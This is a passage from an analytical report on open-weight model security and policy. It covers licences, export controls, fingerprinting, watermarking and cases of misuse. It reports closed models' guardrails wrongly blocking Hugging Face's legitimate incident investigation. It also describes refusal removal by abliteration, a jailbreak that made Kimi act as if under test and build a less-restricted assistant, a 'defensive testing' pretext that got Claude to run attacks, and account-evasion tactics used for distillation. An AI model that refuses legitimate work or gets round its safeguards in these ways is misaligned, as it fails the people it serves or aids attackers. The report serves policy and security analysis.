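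The protected part can instead stay on the developer's server. In SAP, an earlier design that Huang and colleagues used for comparison, the customer runs the first six layers and the developer runs the rest. The developer can then refuse any request, and no physical attack on the customer's machine can reach the layers on the server. But each token requires a round trip to the server, so if that takes 50 milliseconds, a user gets at most 20 tokens per second. Moving the bottom layers to the server, as SOLID's results might suggest, would also send the customer's text to the developer, which the customer wanted to avoid.

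### Using a model without being able to study it

A customer with a fully sealed model has it on site but can do little more with it than a user of a hosted service. Google's machine offers two functions, one for chat requests and one for listing the available models. Nvidia's design keeps the weights and the model's internals from the customer. Researchers can't look for backdoors in the weights, read activations, or repeat tests that require changing the model, like TamperBench. With SOLID, they could examine and alter most of the layers, but the developer would still control whether the model runs.

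A developer could let customers fine-tune a model inside a fully sealed machine without letting them read its weights. Asad and Grunseid measured training in this setting as well as ordinary use. The sealed software could limit the number of training steps and screen the data, and some of the defenses in TamperBench worked much better under those conditions. But customers could make only the changes that the developer's software allows, and they couldn't move the resulting model to another machine.

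Attestation doesn't replace independent research, because it proves that the approved software is running but not that the model is safe or free of hidden behavior. Nvidia explicitly excludes protection against a malicious image from the model's developer, and suggests that customers with high security needs may ask for a source-code review or an outside audit. An auditor needs the developer's permission and works on its terms, whereas anyone can test a published model and report what they find.

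## What has been observed of published models in use

Developers get no records from copies that run on other people's machines, so evidence about how people use published models is indirect. It comes mostly from download counts, outside tests and files that hackers leave exposed by mistake. This evidence often shows that someone used a published model, but it rarely shows that they couldn't have done the same thing with a hosted one.

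### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone on the internet forum 4chan posted a link to a copy.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions for less than $600, using example answers from one of OpenAI's hosted models. Anyone with the leaked weights could have tried the same. The leak showed how quickly weights can spread after they are distributed, but the resulting harm is unknown because nobody could count the copies or see what people did with them. Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July, so the public would have had a similar model within five months even without the leak.

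### Downloads and altered versions

Casper and colleagues counted three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, but this is not the number of users. Hugging Face adds to the count each time software requests certain files, so a company that often restarts its servers can be counted hundreds of times. Someone who copies the model from a colleague isn't counted. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track.

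Altered versions are easier to count because people post them openly. Many are made by abliteration, which finds the pattern of activations linked to refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face match the search term "abliterated". The same altered model may appear several times in different compressed sizes, and the search misses altered models posted under other labels, so the number could be too high or too low.

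*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), by Bahrad Sokhansanj, covers 8,608 repositories of models altered to remove safeguards. In tests of 20 of them, the altered models complied with about four-fifths of unsafe requests, compared with about a fifth for unaltered models. So labels saying that a model's safeguards have been removed are mostly accurate.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the abliteration program Heretic, claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that these models have 13 million downloads in total. Nobody seems to have checked these figures independently. If they are right, the average altered model has about 3,700 downloads, and the total is about what gpt-oss-120b would reach in four or five months at the rate Casper and colleagues counted. That would make altered models a substantial minority interest. Download counts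 don't show whether people use these models for fraud or for something like writing a novel's murder scenes, which the original model refused to do.

### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested models with their refusals removed. The newspaper's article also appears in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Someone at the newspaper used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 complied with requests involving a chemical attack, credit card theft and the sexual abuse of children.

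Abliteration depended on publication, because it requires editing the weights. Google, in its reply to the newspaper, called it "a known technical challenge facing all open models". The test also shows that removing refusals no longer takes much skill. This matters more than the result itself, because laboratory studies had already found that tampering removes refusals.

The test is weaker evidence about danger. It compared the altered models only with the originals, while a fair estimate of marginal risk would also compare them with a search engine or a hosted model whose filters a user had bypassed. A model can also answer a forbidden question incorrectly. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, so its answers are a poor guide to what a much stronger model could do without its safeguards.

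Weidmann also told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, a newer Google model, within 90 minutes of its release. Refusals may therefore protect a published model for only a few hours.

Some safeguards can be bypassed without modifying the weights. CBS News describes how Mindgard, a security company, got around the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 by interfering with the model's instructions and making it respond as if it were in a test environment. The model then produced instructions for weapons and drugs, and set up a second assistant with even fewer limits. The process took a week. Prompt attacks can also work on hosted models, so publication didn't cause this failure, but it limits the response because Moonshot can block the attack only on its own service. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot and received no reply.

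### Attackers who used DeepSeek

The US security company CrowdStrike described the best-documented misuse of a model with published weights in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (October 29, 2026). Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a hacking group linked to China. ARTEX is an open-source program that lets a language model plan an intrusion, run hacking tools and pass work to other copies of itself.

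According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group began using ARTEX on October 17 and targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecom providers, and US defense and semiconductor companies. ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A human operator set the goals and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

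CrowdStrike learned these details partly because the attackers were careless. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) explains that the server controlling the attacks intermittently exposed the group's tools, target lists and agent transcripts. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agents did, but they come from one server, and as of early November neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press account that Bot Mutiny summarized cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

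The number of successful attacks is also uncertain. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 targets, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That figure includes intrusions that CrowdStrike inferred with moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed post-intrusion activity at only nine organizations.

The model seems mainly to have made the attacks faster. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that a hacker typing by hand issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar. In one case the operator gave the agents a 2022 export from a Greek government mail server, and the agents used old authentication keys in it to forge an administrator's login. A skilled person could have done this, but probably not against so many targets at once.

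The publication of DeepSeek's weights would have mattered if Vapor Panda ran its own copy of the model, altered the weights, or rented the model from a company that could offer it only because the weights were public. Nobody has established any of these. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, and CrowdStrike's one-line summary refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", which fits a hosted service at least as well as a downloaded file. ARTEX has no model of its own. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the framework's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

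Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* raises the possibility that the hackers ran models on their own machines to save money. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost $4,200 at Kimi K3's list price of $3 per million. Attackers favor DeepSeek partly because it is cheap, but an espionage group could afford $4,200, so the volume of use doesn't show that the hackers had their own copy of a model.

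The FBI gave a broader picture of ARTEX in a November 13 alert, based on an analysis of programs that attackers controlled. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes the alert, in which the FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of capabilities, fairly low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". All three reasons would apply just as well to a model on DeepSeek's own servers. A local copy also protects attackers from monitoring and account bans. Ding and Anderson, two Bloomberg reporters, write that hackers are drawn to open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings.

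Attackers can also get hosted access under someone else's name. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents between October 3 and November 5. In the most prominent campaign, attackers stole credentials for AI models and used the stolen accounts to pay for the computing they needed to find more credentials. Identity checks do little to stop an attacker who takes over an account that has already passed them.

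Other investigators have found the same preference for DeepSeek. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, obtained scripts and logs from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The firm couldn't always tell which model the hackers had used. It found that they also wanted Western models but considered the guardrails a lot of work to bypass. One group nevertheless used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one operator who let DeepSeek find and attack targets without supervision and had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models.

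TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3 and believed the model was too expensive for hackers to run. Renting machines for K3 costs perhaps $10,000 a week, which a state could easily pay, so hackers may have had no need for K3 because a cheaper model is good enough. Or they may have used K3 without leaving a trace that TeamT5 could find.

A host can catch misuse that gets past a model's filters, as happened in a 2025 case. A Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Claude by presenting its work as defensive tests for a security firm, and Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of an operation against about 30 organizations, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Anthropic could discover and disrupt the attack because the traffic ran through its servers. By contrast, Vapor Panda's campaign was still active when CyberScoop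 wrote about it. DeepSeek could have cut the group off if it was using DeepSeek's own service, but only the defenders at each target could stop it if it had a private copy.

### DeepSeek with and without its filters

These cases leave open how much DeepSeek's own filters would have hindered an attacker. Two independent tests give part of the answer.

In January 2025 the magazine WIRED asked DeepSeek's R1 model politically sensitive questions through DeepSeek's app, through a US hosting company's service, and on the magazine's own computer. The app blocked answers about subjects that the Chinese government censors. The other two versions didn't have this filter, but the model still gave slanted answers to some questions because of its training. Using the same model with and without the provider's software helps isolate the software's effect. However, the test covered only censorship, and a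 filter built to catch political questions may not block requests for help with hacking.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek's R1-0528 from downloaded weights on its own machines and tested how it responded to dangerous requests. With a common jailbreaking technique, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for a set of US models. The test shows that the model's trained refusals were weak against deliberate attempts to get around them. The center didn't send the same requests to DeepSeek's hosted service, so the results can't show how much protection was lost by publishing the weights.

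A more useful experiment would be to send the same cyber requests to DeepSeek's service and to a local copy. If both complied equally often, publication would have removed little protection at the moment of use, and its main effect would be the loss of logs and bans. The FBI's remark about missing guardrails suggests this result, as does Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which examines files that attackers left behind. Most of those attackers persuaded the models to comply without any sophisticated technique, and persuasion doesn't require access to the weights.

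### Hugging Face and the models that refused

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack using advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but their guardrails misclassified the work as an exploit attempt and blocked it. Hugging Face then used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News.

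Publication helped the defender here. A filter that reads only the conversation has trouble telling an investigator from an intruder, since both may paste in the same attack code and ask how it works. Vetted access is meant to solve this, but a company in the middle of an intrusion can't wait long for approval. It may also hesitate to send stolen passwords and internal logs to an outside provider. Running a published model on its own hardware avoids both the delay and the need to share that data.

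This is one company's account of one incident. Hugging Face's business is distributing published models, so it had the expertise to set up an open-weight model quickly, which a hospital or a small manufacturer might lack. The account also doesn't show how much the open-weight models contributed to the investigation, or how it would have gone if Hugging Face had used a hosted model with its cyber safeguards switched off. It is good evidence that a blanket filter can obstruct a legitimate investigator during an incident, but weaker evidence that publishing model weights is the only way to prevent this.

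More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that month that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that open models let outsiders find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied days later that open weights might just as well make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia sells processors to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells hosted access to its models.

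### Copying through hosted accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fake accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach. A cap on each account would therefore hardly have slowed the copying, and Anthropic had to find patterns across many accounts.

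In September the US government made similar accusations in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three, and covers variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It describes how the companies avoided notice:

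- They sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that hide information about the user.
- They used a gray market of proxies, called "transfer stations", to get around limits on which countries could have access.
- They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.
- When a host blocked one route, their software switched to another automatically.

Anthropic had its own server records, which are much better evidence than a download count. But it was accusing its competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the copied answers improved their models. The agencies make the stronger claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. That is hard to reconcile with the technical work some of the companies have published, and settling the question would require comparing models trained with and without the copied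 data.

Several of the accused companies publish models, so an ability copied from a hosted service can end up in a file that anyone can download. Publication didn't make the copying itself possible, since no weights leaked in these cases.

Access tiers still offer some protection, because customers can copy only what appears in the answers they receive. Anthropic's general service mostly blocks its model's cyber abilities. To copy those abilities directly, the owner of a fake account would have to get into a vetted program, steal the account of someone in one, or bypass the filters thousands of times without detection.

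### How long a restriction lasts

Researchers typically measure how far published models lag behind hosted ones by finding the earliest hosted model that performed at least as well as a given published model on the same tests, then counting the months between the two releases. If a hosted model reaches a score in January and a published one first matches it in June, the lag at that score is five months.

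Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, traces the older estimate of the lag, 6 to 12 months, to Epoch AI, a research institute, and notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report repeated it. Epoch AI put the lag at four months in May 2026, and in July the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The estimates use different tests, so the shorter recent figures don't prove that published models are catching up faster.

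The measured lag between published and closed models can depend heavily on the choice of test. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, scored higher than GPT-5 and about level with Gemini 3 Pro on many well-known reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the lag was four months measured against GPT-5 but less than one measured against Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch, although it concedes that K3 trails the best closed models overall. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 and K3's weights came out on July 27, which makes the lag on that task under two months. These comparisons rely largely on results from the developers, who have an incentive to highlight the tests on which their models do well.

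Public benchmarks may also make published models look closer to hosted models than they are. A developer can train for a well-known test, and the score then overstates what the model can do on an unfamiliar problem. Cyber tasks better reflect the abilities that access tiers restrict, but solving a set challenge differs from breaking into a defended network. Hosted release dates can also make the lag look shorter. If a company finishes a model in January and launches it in April, a published model that matches it in August is four months behind the launch but seven months behind the model's completion.

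Applying the institute's range to models that developers have kept in restricted tiers gives a rough idea of how long each restriction might last.

| Restricted model | First offered | After four months | After seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | January 2027 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
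| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 |

The lag is an average over past models, so these dates aren't forecasts, and a model that is unusually good at one thing may keep its lead for longer. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it considered the model's cyber abilities exceptional, so the average lag may well be too short for that model.

The table shows why early access matters to defenders. The first Project Glasswing partners, who joined in April, had four to seven months with Mythos Preview before a typical published model would match it. The partners that Anthropic announced in June had two to five months. Security teams that applied when access widened in October would have been near the end of that period, but they got Mythos 5.1, which started a new one. Restricting access in this way gives participants time to find and repair flaws, but organizations outside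 the program benefit little unless participants repair software that everyone uses.

Distillation probably shortens the lag. The US agencies claim that it significantly speeds up Chinese companies' development, so better detection of fake accounts could lengthen the lag. Tiers that hide cyber abilities from ordinary customers may also lengthen the lag for those abilities. This might help explain why the institute's range for cyber tasks reaches seven months while Epoch AI's general figure is four, but the difference in methods could explain it just as well.

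The lag for cyber abilities could also grow because some developers have started to limit them. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept back the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, all after a Chinese government proposal to restrict such exports. If other developers do the same, the estimate of four to seven months will be too short for hacking, even if published models keep pace in everything else. But the delay would end for everyone if even one developer published a capable model without those limits.

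## Licences, hosting services and export controls after publication

Law can influence developers before they publish a model. Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba all held something back from recent releases after a Chinese government proposal. After publication, no law can stop copying, but developers can still sue people and companies they can find, and governments can fine or ban them. These measures work much better against a cloud company with offices and a bank account than against an anonymous hacker with a private copy.

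### Three licences

The MIT licence, originally a software licence, is the simplest in common use for published weights. DeepSeek has used it for its main models since R1 in January 2025. The weights of its V3 model, released a month earlier, came with a list of banned uses. The standard MIT wording, which AboutCode's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces from an earlier Kimi licence, lets anyone use, change and sell the work "without restriction". The only condition is to keep the copyright notice, so a DeepSeek user may train away the model's refusals and sell the result.

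Meta's licences for its Llama models are stricter. Since Llama 2 in July 2023, a company with more than 700 million monthly users has needed Meta's permission to use the models. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a way to lock out rivals, and mentioned TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* counts users in the month before the model's release, so a company that passes 700 million later doesn't need permission for that version, though it might for the next one.

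The Llama agreement also makes a use policy part of the contract. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans spam, fake reviews and impersonation without consent, among other things. It also withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from some users because of where they are based. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a page in Microsoft's cloud catalogue, identifies these users as people and companies based in the European Union.

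Moonshot's Kimi K3 License is aimed mainly at companies that sell access to the model. Such a company needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million from all sources over any 12 months. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A hospital with far more revenue can run K3 for its own staff without an agreement, because the licence exempts internal use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only this display requirement to the MIT text.

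| | MIT, as used by DeepSeek | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs separate permission | Nobody | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | Companies that sell access to the model and have over $20 million in yearly revenue |
| Credit | Keep the copyright notice | Keep a notice and display "Built with Llama" | Keep the notice; the largest products display the name |
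| Banned uses | None | A long list | No list, but use must be lawful |
| Excluded places | None | The EU, for multimodal models | None |

The permission and location clauses create access tiers of a kind, giving users different rights depending on a company's size, business or address. But everyone who downloads the weights gets the same capabilities. None of the three texts includes anything like Anthropic's vetting of security teams. The closest case came in November 2024, when Meta allowed US defense agencies and their contractors to use Llama for military work that its policy prohibits for others.

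### Who could sue

Usually only the developer can enforce a model's licence. If a scammer uses Llama to cheat someone, the victim may have a claim against the scammer, but not under Meta's licence, because the victim isn't a party to it.

The developer's legal position depends on whether copyright protects the weights. A contract binds only people who accepted it, but copyright also binds a stranger who got the file from a friend. In 2008 a US appeals court ruled in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that the owner of copyrighted free software could enforce its licence conditions through copyright law. The same reasoning would probably cover K3's revenue clause if weights can have a copyright. But US copyright requires a human author, as another appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. People write the training software and choose the data, but nobody chooses the value of any particular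 weight. That seems to me a fairly strong argument against protection in the US, though other countries may decide differently.

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a developer can enforce a licence for published weights. In the closest case, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court sided in 2025 with Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company that had copied the model behind one of Douyin's photo effects. The court protected the model's structure and parameters under unfair competition law, which doesn't require a copyright. This protection helps a developer against a commercial rival, but probably not against a hobbyist.

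A developer that wins a lawsuit over its licence may still recover little money. Moonshot could claim the fee that a cloud company should have paid, but Meta would struggle to show how much a spam campaign had cost it. Llama's licence lets Meta end a user's rights and demand that they delete the model, and it requires disputes to go to California courts. K3's licence has no clause on termination or on which country's law applies, so the parties might first argue over where to hold the lawsuit.

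Developers cannot enforce their licences against some users. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. Meta replied that its policy forbade this use, but the company had no practical way to stop them.

### Terms that disappear in copies

Licence terms often disappear as people modify a model and pass it on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a project used a model, the project had dropped the restrictive terms and carried a permissive licence. Some developers may have meant that licence to cover only their own code, so the figure doesn't measure deliberate violations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that modified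 copies of models on Hugging Face also often carry looser licences than the originals allowed.

A later user who sees only the MIT label has no reason to suspect that the original model had a list of banned uses, so it would be hard to argue that they agreed to it.

Commercial products can hide a model's origin more completely. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere didn't mention Moonshot's Kimi when it launched the model in March 2026, and a user discovered the connection only because Cursor's traffic still contained a model name. Moonshot then said that Anysphere had authorization through Fireworks AI, so Anysphere didn't necessarily breach the licence.

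### Recognizing a copied model

A developer that suspects a breach can look for a fingerprint, a feature that identifies a model even after someone has changed it. If it can get the suspect's weights, it can compare them with its own. Treat each model's weights as one long list of numbers, θ and θ′. Their similarity is

cos(θ, θ′) = θ·θ′ / (|θ| |θ′|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, found that the similarity stayed close to 1 in fine-tuned copies and was near 0 for models trained separately.

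A copier can defeat this simple comparison by rearranging the weights so that the model still gives the same answers. For example, they can multiply an attention head's query matrix Q and key matrix K by the same rotation R. Both matrices then look different, but the model uses their product, and

(QR)(KR)ᵀ = QRRᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ.

*HuRef* checks whether one model was derived from another by comparing products of weight matrices that stay the same when the weights are rearranged. The method still requires the suspect model's weights, and a company that offers its model only as a hosted service won't hand those over without a court order.

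A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model before release to identify hosted copies. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained models to give a particular reply to a secret, meaningless prompt. The owner sends the prompt to a suspected copy and checks the reply. The fingerprint still worked after ordinary fine-tuning in the paper's tests, but it is a kind of backdoor, and a copier who learns the prompt can train the model to ignore it. A host can also block strange prompts before they reach the model.

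Developers can also trace leaked weights by putting a different fingerprint in each customer's copy. In January 2024 someone posted a model from the French company Mistral online. Mistral's chief executive said that a customer's employee had leaked it and that the copy was watermarked. He didn't demand that it be taken down.

Watermarks in a model's output work differently, since they identify the text a model writes. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues use the previous token and a secret to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens. The software then makes green tokens slightly more likely. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens without the watermark should contain about γT green ones. A detector that finds G of them calculates

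z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With half the vocabulary green, a 200-token text should have about 100 green tokens. If it has 130, z is about 4.2, which would happen by chance roughly once in 90,000 texts. Paraphrasing weakens the signal because it replaces many of the tokens.

Anyone running published weights can leave out a watermark that is added by the software that picks tokens. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu, Li and colleagues successfully trained models to produce the watermark from the weights alone, but it faded with further training on ordinary text. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that developers of open-weight models can't enforce labels on AI-generated content. A watermark can catch a careless user who changes nothing, but if a company has fine-tuned and renamed a model, a fingerprint based on the weights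 has a decent chance of exposing it.

### Repositories and cloud companies

Most people get published weights from a few websites, and a developer can use those sites to learn who its first users are. Hugging Face lets developers require an account, contact details and acceptance of the licence before a download, and approve each request by hand. This strengthens a contract claim, because the developer has a record that a particular person agreed to the terms. But an approved user can post the file elsewhere, where others can download it without going through these steps.

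Repositories can also remove files. After the LLaMA leak in 2023, Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a software hosting site, which took down a tool for downloading the weights. US law encourages websites to act on such notices without waiting for a court, so Meta didn't have to prove that it owned a copyright in the weights. Hugging Face acted on its own judgment in 2022 when it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board.

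The MIT licence allows people to remove a model's refusals, so a repository that wanted to take down the modified models would often have to rely on its own rules.

Cloud companies that serve a published model can apply the usual controls for hosted models. Willison (2026) counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, on the day Moonshot published the weights, most at the same price as Moonshot. K3's licence requires most of these companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which could use it to demand cyber filters or abuse reporting that the public licence does not require.

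Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Rules for hosting companies would therefore affect a lot of use. But the figure excludes people who run models privately, including those with the strongest reasons to conceal their use.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe but exempts some open models from part of the rules. A developer that qualifies doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on its model. It must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

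To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that limit the number of users or require a separate licence for some commercial uses. DeepSeek's MIT licence meets these conditions, while the Llama 4 and K3 licences probably don't.

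The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The largest Chinese models took about twice that, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Their developers therefore have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whatever the licence. Developers have difficulty reporting incidents when they can't see how people use their models, and protecting weights against theft makes little sense once anyone can download them.

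The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which would discourage companies there from using it but wouldn't disable existing copies.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards usually doesn't take on a developer's legal duties. Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Other laws still apply to what the person does with the modified model.

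### Where export controls can work

Khawam (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". The published file is a poor chokepoint because US export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can freely obtain. A January 2025 rule on model weights, which the government rescinded that May, also exempted published weights. The better targets are models that a company still hosts, weights that it hasn't released and the chips needed to train the next model.

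The order that interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how much power a government has over a hosted model. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to National Law Review, a second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable returned on July 1. The order's legal basis is still uncertain. Harvard Law Review notes that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a model answers a foreign person's question.

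According to Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the day after the first letter and advertised that customers anywhere could run it themselves. A similar letter to Z.ai could have stopped its hosted service, but not the use of copies already downloaded.

A government could instead require permission before a developer publishes. In the United States, this might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. US courts have treated encryption source code as speech, but programmers write source code for other people to read, and nobody writes or reads weights in that way.

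### US measures against Chinese models

The United States hasn't banned ordinary businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would mainly limit what the companies can buy and wouldn't remove their models from American computers.

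The administration also reportedly considered an order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. The order would apply directly to cloud companies, but their customers could move to hosts abroad or run the models themselves. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relayed a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular models. Users could easily avoid a ban on one model by slightly altering a copy and renaming it.

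Congress has concentrated on the government's own purchases. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes two proposals:

- The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for purposes such as security research.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It also covers models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation.

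The second proposal would make fingerprints important to suppliers. Comparing weights could identify a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, but a distilled model contains none of the original's weights, so a supplier might sell one without knowing it.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee recommended going further, with a ban in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The ban is still only a recommendation. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

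The strongest measure already in force has, since November 19, required US suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Data centers already providing these services have until February 17, 2027, to get permission.

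This rule can delay future models but does not affect those already published. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, was also running late with GLM-5.5. Better Chinese-made chips might shorten the delays, which would affect a model's honest users as much as its hackers.

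### China's draft export rules

China's government proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to a list of banned or restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations, about five times as many as for the largest Chinese models so far.
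- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, use or safety.

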